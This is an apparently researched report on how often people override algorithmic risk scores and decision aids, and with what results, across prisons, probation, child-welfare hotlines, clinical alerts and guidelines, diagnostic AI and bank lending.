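Minnesota prison staff also frequently overrode the state's own screening tool, designed specifically for sexual offending, when they assigned risk levels to people about to leave prison. Rocque reports in *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* that these overrides made prediction significantly worse among 650 people released in 2012. The finding weakens a common argument for overrides, that general risk tools weren't built for people convicted of sexual offenses.

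Prison staff can override a classification tool so often that the score has little effect on where people live. The University of New Mexico's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* shows custody levels in February 2024 under two tools. On the first, 65% of 688 prisoners scored at Level I, the least restrictive, but only 4% were living at that level. On the second, the figures were 47% and 5% of 3,399 prisoners. Staff must have placed at least 61% of the first group and 43% of the second at a level other than the one they scored. At these rates, some other rule is deciding where people live, perhaps one based on sentence length or available beds.

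### How supervision affects the evidence

Probation data largely avoid selective observation, because everyone is living in the community. But an upward override changes how the officer treats the person. In the 2016 federal study, officers had 3.1 contacts a month with each person they raised from low to high, or with others who knew the person, such as employers. For people who stayed at low, the figure was 1.1. Of all the people raised from low to any higher level, 55% received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with 10% of those who stayed at low.

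If supervision and treatment prevent crime, a correct override can look like a mistake. Suppose officers raised the risk level of people whose real chance of rearrest was 8%, twice the usual figure for the low level, and closer supervision then cut it in half. Their rearrest rate would be 4%, the same as if the officers had chosen people at random. Downward overrides can also look worse than they were, because people who get less supervision may offend more as a result. But frequent contact could make upward overrides look better, because it gives officers more chances to notice an offense.

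In the 2020 study, the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels because both figures cover the same 27,480 people and the same arrests, sorted in two different ways. The figures would match whatever effect supervision had, so they can't rule out good supervision as an explanation for the results, although the study uses them to do so.

In the 2016 data, people whom officers raised from low to high had about as much contact as people whom the score had placed at high (3.1 and 3.3 contacts a month). Their rearrest rates were 4.2% and 32.0%. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, similar supervision should have left them with similar rates. Supervision may be hiding a modest amount of insight on the officers' part, but it can hardly explain a gap that large. Measuring that insight would require varying supervision independently of the override, ideally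 at random.

### Ceilings on override rates

Federal policy is that overrides should be relatively rare, but it sets no numerical limit. In their 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues cite guidance for users of the tools suggesting that staff should override no more than 10% of assessments, and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. The limits are low because overrides have usually made predictions less accurate. But nobody had calculated the best rate, and Cohen and colleagues left that to future research.

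The existing evidence gives little support to any particular ceiling on override rates. Federal officers overrode risk tools in close to 10% of cases in both studies, and the Canadian officers in Guay and Parent's study did so in 6.5%, but neither group's overrides improved prediction. A ceiling also treats all overrides alike, so an office can comply by dropping correct ones.

Banning overrides also has risks. Officers who can't change a risk level may supervise a low-risk person closely anyway, or adjust their assessment answers to get the score they want. A strict limit on the override rate creates the same temptation, and the rate would then fall while the decisions stayed the same. A recorded override at least preserves the original score, so researchers can compare it with what happened later.

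The Board of Parole's policy was to review its guidelines every six months instead of relying on a fixed number. It would look at how often officials departed from the guidelines and whether their reasons were good enough, and change the ranges if necessary. The federal probation system eventually did something similar for its largest group of overrides, which involved people convicted of sex offenses. Research showed that its tool did predict reoffending by this group, and that many of them had lower rearrest rates than other people under supervision. After that, the system changed its policy, and officers now have to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign such a person a supervision level.

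## How often child-abuse hotline screeners override the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When they override it, they usually decline to investigate a family that the tool marks as high risk, whereas probation officers nearly always override towards caution.

### From the call to the decision

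Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, started using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones the hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the household's members in county records and writes a report, which takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

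For these discretionary reports, the tool uses county records to estimate how likely it is that a judge will remove each child from home within two years. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the report gets the highest score of any child in it. (The first version also predicted further calls to the hotline, but the county dropped that part because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.) The screener then recommends investigating the report or "screening it out", and a supervisor decides. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

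The score leads to a recommendation only at the two ends of the scale:

| Period | Default: investigate | Default: screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 10 or less, with all children 12 or older |
| From October 2019 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 12 or less, with all children 7 or older |

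Since November 2018, screeners have seen the words "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" in these cases instead of a number. Only a supervisor can override either default. In an April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described nearly the same rules, with the age limit for the high-risk default at under 16. It also said that supervisors override the defaults "regularly". According to the county's current web page on the tool, it is still in use and is meant to support professional judgment, not replace it.

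### How often supervisors override

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff overrode 39% of the tool's recommendations to investigate, according to the county's 2019 summary. All of these overrides were permissive, because the tool could not yet recommend screening a report out.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives later figures for both defaults, covering roughly the first year after October 2019. It counts each child in each report separately and merges reports that arrived within two weeks of each other.

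| Default | Cases | Overrides | Override rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 5,113 | 928 | 18% | Permissive |
| Screen out | 1,741 | 339 | 19% | Protective |
| Both | 6,854 | 1,267 | 18% | 73% permissive |

About two-thirds of all cases had no default. In the rest, supervisors rejected the two defaults at almost the same rate. Most overrides were permissive only because the high-risk default applied three times as often as the other.

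The permissive rates for the earlier and later periods, 39% and 18%, aren't directly comparable because the first counts reports and the second counts children. In July 2019 the county also began to investigate almost every new report about a family that already had an open case. Such families made up 15% of the later cases, and following the default for them is weak evidence of what staff thought of the score. A software fault produced some wrong scores throughout the earlier period, so some of that period's overrides rejected recommendations that the tool should not have made.

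The rate at which staff agree with the tool also overstates its influence, because they would have investigated many of the same families without it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince retroactively scored reports from before the tool existed. After adjusting for differences between the periods, they estimate that the investigation rate rose from 56% to 77% for high-risk children and fell from 33% to about 25% for children under the low-risk default.

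### What happened to the children

The same evaluation followed the children for 180 days:

| Default and decision | Cases | Another report | Removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, followed | 4,185 | 39.6% | 9.3% |
| Investigate, overridden | 928 | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| Screen out, followed | 1,402 | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| Screen out, overridden | 339 | 18.6% | 2.7% |

Overrides made hardly any difference to how often families were reported again. That suggests supervisors had little extra insight, although an investigation may itself prevent or prompt later reports. Both kinds of override look better when judged by removals. Children whom supervisors chose not to investigate were rarely removed later, and low-risk children whom they chose to investigate were removed nine times as often as low-risk children whom they didn't. But a removal usually follows an investigation, so investigated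 families were bound to have more removals, whereas new reports can come in about any family.

The permissive overrides look better when compared with decisions from the years before the tool. In those years, staff screened out about half of the children who would have counted as high risk, and 7.1% of the children they screened out were removed within 180 days. After the default was introduced, staff screened out far fewer high-risk children, and 2.8% of those were removed. The removal rate also fell among high-risk children whom the county investigated, but by a much smaller proportion, from 12.4% to 9.3%. We would expect this pattern if the default mainly prevented the worst decisions to screen out. However, the pandemic began partway through the later period and could have affected all of that period's numbers.

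Investigators don't know the score, so their decisions give some evidence of whether protective overrides were needed. They opened a case, or linked the family to an existing one, for 16% of the low-risk children supervisors chose to investigate, compared with 51% of the high-risk children. If opening or linking a case means the investigation was needed, about five out of six protective overrides were unnecessary. By the break-even formula, the overrides were still worthwhile if missing a child who needs help is more than about five times as bad as a needless investigation.

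In its 2024 summary, the county planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse.

### Wrong scores on the screen

The software fault made it possible to test whether people follow a tool when it is wrong. Until February 2019, database queries returned zeros instead of some facts about families, including parts of their history with child welfare. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records.

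After the county disclosed the problem, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have displayed. The study covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

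Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When the correct score would have triggered the default to investigate, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Among the families investigated in the 11-to-15 range, investigators opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

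They were worse at catching scores that were too high. Staff overrode 34% of all displayed defaults to investigate and 43% of those that the correct score would not have triggered, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had some ability to spot mistaken defaults, but they still followed most of them. Some of these mistakes may have been trivial, because a family that should have scored 17 but was shown as 18 has nearly the same risk.

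The study is good evidence that people can catch data errors, which is one of the standard reasons for allowing overrides. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve on a score that is working properly, because the study uses the tool's corrected score as the right answer. The fault also affected families with particular kinds of records, not a random set, and those families may have differed from others in ways that a screener would hear about on the phone.

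De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff compensated well for wrong scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool, with 16 junior screeners hired afterwards and 49 temporary staff. They found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for wrong scores. Junior staff could open the same records and may have learned to check them from senior colleagues.

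Senior screeners recommended investigation more often than the others at every displayed score, even after the researchers controlled for the type of allegation and other details. Because the difference appears at every score, senior staff seem to have preferred a lower cut-off for investigation. Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely, so the two groups probably ranked some families differently as well. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference. The study had no good measure of actual maltreatment, and the researchers didn't try to judge which group made better decisions.

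### Overrides and racial disparities

Researchers disagree about whether the staff corrected the tool's racial bias or the reverse. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues argued that the staff corrected the tool. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), research on the Allegheny tool found that its predictions alone would have led to racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

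Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan (2023) argued in favor of the tool. They compared Black and white children before and after its introduction, using reports that the tool didn't affect as a control group. According to the county's research summary, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated children, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein was on it.

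Both findings can be true because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who used the tool against the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared such staff against staff who had no tool.

The Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince figures suggest that the default did more than the score itself to reduce disparities among children at similar risk. Before the tool, the county investigated 59% of Black children and 52% of white children who would have been high risk, after adjustment for other differences. Afterwards it investigated 78% of both groups, so supervisors were overriding the high-risk default about equally often for each. In the score categories without a default, the gap barely changed:

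| Risk category | Black–white gap before the tool | Gap with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk default | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Low, no default | 6.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Medium, no default | 3.6 points | 5.5 points |
| High, no default | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
| High-risk default | 7.1 points | −0.7 points |

Only the change in the last row is clearly larger than chance. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that staff investigated reports about Black children more often at almost every displayed score. They attribute the gap to other features of the reports and to the software fault, which inflated white children's scores more often than Black children's.

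Even if screeners treat Black and white children with the same score equally, a large overall gap in investigation rates can remain, because Black children make up a larger share of high-scoring reports. The unadjusted share of Black children whom the county investigated rose from 49% to 57%, while the share of white children rose from 42% to 43%. The gap nearly doubled, from about 7 points to 13. The mix of reports also changed between the two periods, so the tool wasn't necessarily the cause.

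Which gap matters depends on whether the score is a fair measure of danger. The score predicts removals, so if the county and its courts used to remove Black children too readily, Black children's scores will be too high. Treating children with the same score alike would then repeat that bias, and overrides that favored Black families would correct it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment in each group, so a narrower gap in investigations could mean fairer treatment or more missed harm.

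### A randomized trial without a default

Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial of its tool, mainly for practical reasons. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a Colorado county that used a similar tool, also with a score from 1 to 20. The tool made no recommendation there, so staff had nothing to override. The trial tests the effect of showing staff a score they can use as they like.

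Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, they could also look up each child's score. The score was based on the family's history, not on the current allegation. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

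The researchers then looked for signs of abuse or neglect in statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined this measure with five others, such as avoidable emergency visits, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). All six measures differed in the same direction, but none was significant at the 5% level on its own. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The evidence that the tool helped is encouraging but not strong.

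Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families than teams without it, or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. Notes from meetings where the team had the score mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score didn't have to piece together the family's history, so they had more time for the new allegation.

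The researchers also asked whether the county should have required an investigation above some score, as Allegheny's default nearly does. The best candidates for such a rule were children with a score of 20 whom the teams had screened out. When teams couldn't see the score, these children later fared almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the harm index. When teams could see it, the gap was about 0.1. Showing the score apparently achieved most of what a mandatory rule could, although this finding rests on a small group of children (*p* = 0.070).

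In a second calculation, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that dropping the staff's other investigations would have done no harm, which favors the tool. Even so, the teams with the score did about as well as the tool alone, or slightly better. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the tool together would outperform the tool alone, but the difference in children's health could easily be due to chance. The tool was also at a disadvantage because it didn't use information about the current allegation. The social workers always had this important information, which may be why they used their discretion well, unlike many bail judges.

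### Checklists that staff fill in

About two-thirds of US states use some version of an older kind of tool, Structured Decision Making, in which a worker answers questions about the family and the answers determine the risk level. According to Allegheny's research summary, such checklists often include subjective questions. Staff can therefore adjust their answers instead of overriding the result, as in probation. Allegheny's screeners are much less able to do this because their tool takes most of its facts from county databases.

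Checklists may also give staff more reason to override than statistical models do. In California, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) compared a checklist, the Structured Decision Making risk assessment, with a statistical model similar to Allegheny's. Of the 7% of children the model ranked highest for risk, 75% entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group that the checklist rated very high risk. If a checklist ranks families less accurately, more of its recommendations will be wrong, and staff could be right to override it more often.

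## How often clinicians override alerts and guidelines

Clinicians override most drug alerts, largely because most of the alerts aren't worth following. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software applies fixed rules to it and to the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines, age and kidney tests. If the prescription triggers a rule, for example by combining two drugs that can disturb the heartbeat when taken together, a warning appears before the doctor can sign. The doctor can cancel or change the prescription, or override the alert. Some systems ask for a reason, usually from a list, and a few alerts block the prescription altogether.

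### Override rates for drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Rates were 46% to 95% for allergy alerts and 74% to 97% for alerts about poor kidney function. The widest range, 2% to 87%, was for alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients.

More recent rates vary just as much. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024. The alerts warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. The override rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% for everyone else. Clinicians probably treated past use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. Rheumatologists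 overrode 57% of the alerts they saw, while emergency doctors overrode 4%.

Other alerts recommend treatment. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the pressure again, so many of these overrides postponed a decision rather than rejecting the advice.

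Override rates also depend on how a hospital presents an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Clinicians went ahead with about 3% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 46% of those that triggered a warning and 99% of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital used reminders for less serious problems, so the differences reflect both how serious the problem was and how hard it was to proceed.

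Most of these figures come from computer logs, which can miss overrides, for example when a doctor cancels a prescription after an alert and then enters it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* therefore counted re-entering an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Direct observation avoids some of this problem. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

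### Why the rates are so high

A doctor who judges alerts perfectly and one who ignores them all can have similar override rates. If 10 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger, a doctor who overrides only the false alarms will override 90% of the alerts, while a doctor who never reads them will override 100% and miss every danger.

Overriding alerts without reading them can be reasonable. If a doctor can't tell the 10 real warnings from the 90 false ones, any given alert has a 90% chance of being wrong. By the break-even formula, overriding every alert then does less harm than obeying every alert, unless ignoring a real warning is more than nine times as bad as needlessly changing a prescription.

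Many false alarms come from rules that are correct in general but don't fit the patient. When doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software warned about taking both, because it still treated the old prescription as active. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one meant for doctors admitting patients to the hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

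*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, which leads clinicians to miss real dangers too. At one hospital, clinicians overrode every one of 42,195 alerts about kidney function in the year to April 2018. Reviewers examined 300 alerts that recommended a different dose and judged that only 12.5% should have appeared. They approved 90.5% of the overrides. That rate was high because the alerts were poor, since clinicians who override every alert aren't distinguishing good ones from bad.

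### Audits of individual overrides

In an audit, pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart to decide whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues' review includes three large audits. The first sampled 600 of 82,889 outpatient overrides. The second covered hospital inpatients. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from the US patient-safety agency, reports that clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts for these patients in three years. The third audit examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's. The table shows the share of overrides that the auditors considered appropriate.

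| Type of alert | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | n/a |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| All types reviewed | 53% | About 60% | 82% |

The kidney figures differ so much at least partly because the alerts differed. Before the intensive care audit, the hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the audit concerned minerals such as potassium and magnesium, and the auditors considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

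Age alerts in intensive care show the opposite pattern. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of them, and auditors approved just 3 of the 21 overrides they examined. The researchers suggested that clinicians followed these alerts because they were the most specific to the patient.

Auditors' standards also affect the results. In the outpatient audit, 12% of drug-interaction overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices in the same three years and put the figure at 68%, based on 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Auditors within each team usually agreed with one another, which shows only that each team applied its own criteria consistently.

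The intensive care audit gives some evidence that the overrides its auditors judged inappropriate were riskier. Possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The people who assessed the injuries didn't know which overrides the auditors had approved. However, 52 of the 56 injuries could have had another cause, and 36 were abnormal readings on a heart tracing.

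These audits leave out the alerts that doctors obeyed, so they miss patients who went without a useful drug because of a false alarm. They therefore can't show whether doctors override too much or too little overall.

### Scans that the rule advises against

Doctors override in the protective direction when they suspect a blood clot in the lungs. The Wells rule scores how likely a clot is. For a score of 4 or less, it recommends a blood test called a D-dimer before a CT scan, because a normal result makes a clot very unlikely in these patients. A doctor who orders the scan without the D-dimer, or despite a normal result, is being more cautious about a missed clot but exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye.

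AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* reports that 25% to 37% of CT scans in one study went against a guideline, depending on the guideline and how it was scored. About 22% had no support from any of the three major guidelines. These are percentages of scans performed, so they exclude patients who were not scanned, as the guideline advised.

Ordering a scan reveals whether the caution was necessary, unlike detaining a defendant. At a Boston hospital, Zihao Yan and colleagues compared scans that followed the Wells rule with scans that didn't. Clinicians overrode the rule for 589 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Scans that followed the rule were more likely to find a clot, Medical Xpress reported in *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017).

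*Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* applied four rules retrospectively to 1,566 scans at another hospital. Seventeen percent of the scans showed a clot.

| Rule | Scans that found a clot | Scans that found a clot when doctors bypassed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PERC | 18% | 6% |
| Wells | 19% | 11% |
| Revised Geneva | 26% | 13% |
| YEARS | 18% | 6% |

A lower figure in the last column doesn't by itself prove that the overrides were mistakes, because any accurate rule will direct scans towards the patients most likely to have a clot. If the only alternative had been to send the patient home, a scan with a 6% chance of finding a clot would be worthwhile as long as missing one was more than about 16 times as bad as a needless scan. With a 13% chance, missing a clot would only have to be more than about 7 times as bad. Many doctors would accept either figure.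 But the overrides are harder to defend because the alternative for many of these patients was a cheap blood test, which could have avoided a lot of scans while missing few clots.

Scans ordered on a "clinical hunch", meaning the record mentioned neither a rule nor a D-dimer, found a clot 15% of the time. Doctors' unaided judgment therefore did only slightly worse than the average for all scans, although these patients may have had more obvious symptoms.

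### Blood thinners and the missing side effect

Guidelines are harder to evaluate when following them can also cause harm. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners such as warfarin reduce that risk but can cause serious bleeding. The CHADS<sub>2</sub> score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. From 2006, US guidelines recommended blood thinners for patients with 2 points or more.

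Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied 113,270 US veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and the nearly 5,800 doctors who treated them. They took a doctor's first mention of the stroke-risk score in a clinical note as the start of its use. After that, blood thinner prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. The doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. Many of these overrides left high-scoring patients untreated, which is permissive about stroke risk, even if the doctor was being cautious about bleeding.

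To test whether the departures were justified, the researchers used eight randomized trials to estimate how much each kind of patient would benefit from treatment. The departures mostly didn't match differences in benefit. Doctors seemed to choose whom to treat about as well as a random draw would. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed caused.

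The same researchers later came close to the opposite conclusion in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025). The trials couldn't show which patients were most likely to bleed because of the drug, and the earlier estimates had in effect assumed that this risk was unrelated to the benefit. The 2025 paper found that the veterans with the most to gain from treatment also tended to have the highest underlying risk of bleeding.

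As a simplified example, suppose warfarin cuts one patient's yearly risk of a stroke by 10 percentage points and another's by 4. If it raises both patients' bleeding risk by 2 points, the first patient should get it first. But if it raises the first patient's bleeding risk by 8 points and the second's by 1, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the second patient gains more (a net 3 points against 2).

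If the extra bleeding from treatment is unrelated to the benefit, no doctor in the researchers' model did better than the score. If it is proportional to the patient's underlying bleeding risk, more than 90% did better, and following the guideline strictly could be worse than treating patients at random. Existing trials are not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. The doctors appeared to weigh bleeding against strokes, while the score covers only strokes.

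Doctors' fear of bleeding may still be exaggerated. The earlier paper cites a survey in which doctors estimated that warfarin causes bleeding in the brain more than ten times as often as research has found.

### When the patients are doctors

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) examined how often patients in Sweden followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often than otherwise similar patients, which suggests that departures from guidelines don't come mainly from ignorance.

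Finkelstein and colleagues also found that the gap was larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical justification. That suggests expertise, since we would expect informed people to ignore weak advice first. Two of the researchers had previously found that patients with a close relative who is a doctor have better health, according to Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow*. But doctors' families may be healthier for many reasons, and the guideline study didn't link departures from the guidelines to health outcomes. Doctors may also be overconfident about treating themselves.

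### Overriding AI predictions

When an AI system is more accurate than most of the people using it, overriding it usually makes the result worse. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its answer in 104 of those.

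| Clinicians | Initial disagreements | AI answer rejected | Final diagnosis correct after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 34% | 42% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 16% | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 20% | 17% |
| All | 499 | 21% | 32% |

When clinicians accepted the AI's answer, they were right 96% of the time. There were more than two possible diagnoses, so in some of the rejected cases both the clinician and the AI may have been wrong. The clinicians were also working from images and probably knew little that the AI didn't, so they lacked the best reason for overriding it. In a clinic, they could have asked the patient about pain or hearing loss.

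In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI about a scan, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. Most of the radiologists' errors in these disagreements were missed cancers. Letting a consultant overrule the AI would therefore be about as accurate as a coin toss, and worse than one if a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm.

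Clinicians can also fail to override when they should. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians making treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure were less accurate when they saw wrong AI predictions than when they worked alone. Hiding the wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatment to the same level as without AI, but clinicians still left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Economists have proposed withholding doubtful recommendations to reduce excessive deference, but in this study it solved only part of the problem.

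Override rates for AI advice can change quickly as developers improve a tool and staff learn to use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. The tool shows a red alert for a serious concern. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert still in place, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. After Penda made the tool more reliable and encouraged staff to use it, the figure fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for those who couldn't. Clinicians who could see the alerts also made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

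## How often loan officers override credit scores

Unlike probation officers, loan officers mostly override to be more lenient, lending to people whose credit scores fall below the cut-off. Banks can therefore check most overrides by looking at whether the borrower repaid.

### Overrides at German savings banks

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) examines consumer loans at German savings banks, which accepted 97.8% of applications. The rating system approved fewer than 82% of applications, and loan officers overrode it to accept more than 16%. The score accounted for 61% of the final rejections. In the other 39%, officers turned down people whom the system would have accepted.

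These figures imply roughly the following override rates for every 1,000 applications:

| Rating system's recommendation | Applications | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | About 825 | About 9 declined | 1% |
| Decline | About 175 | About 160 approved | Over 90% |

When officers reverse nine out of ten recommendations to decline, such a recommendation works more like a request for a second look. If the banks treated it that way, some of these decisions were closer to manual reviews than to overrides.

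Officers used their discretion most for existing customers and for people of medium credit quality. They based their overrides largely on soft information, which is hard to verify or put into numbers, such as an impression of someone's character, especially when customers had no credit history, as with some younger people. For customers who had a history, officers relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line. Some of these overrides may therefore have given a different weight to facts the score already used.

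Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. What this implies about the officers' judgment depends on which other loans are the comparison group. If the discretionary loans did as well as those the system had approved, the officers must have found the safer applicants among those it had rejected. If they only did as well as loans with the same rating, the officers' judgment was no more accurate than the rating. Either result is better than in probation, where overrides made predictions worse.

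### What people add to the score

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested discretion in an experiment with a company that supplies a large group of lenders with machine-generated credit scores for their monthly credit decisions. Half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the score using their own judgment.

*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders after lenders used a slider to depart from the recommended credit limit. The combination is encouraging because a lender can easily reduce late payments by giving less credit, but that would tend to shrink orders. However, the lenders chose whose limits to adjust, and some of those customers may have been improving anyway. A slider also allows small corrections, whereas most overrides of a credit score turn a rejection into an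 approval.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. According to slides for the study, people decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI system did. In mid-2023 the company put loan officers back in charge and showed them the AI's recommendations. Officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests diverged from the company's.

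The company's officers wrote comments on their decisions, which showed the researchers what kind of soft information the officers used. A discussion of the study, *AI-assisted Lending*, lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow problems. For example, the AI's data may show that someone sued the borrower, while the officer can find out that the dispute was trivial.

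Soft information can also mislead. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that using it led to worse loans at a large US credit union when officers were busy. Officers need time to judge whether a customer's story is true, and may believe it if they are rushed.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

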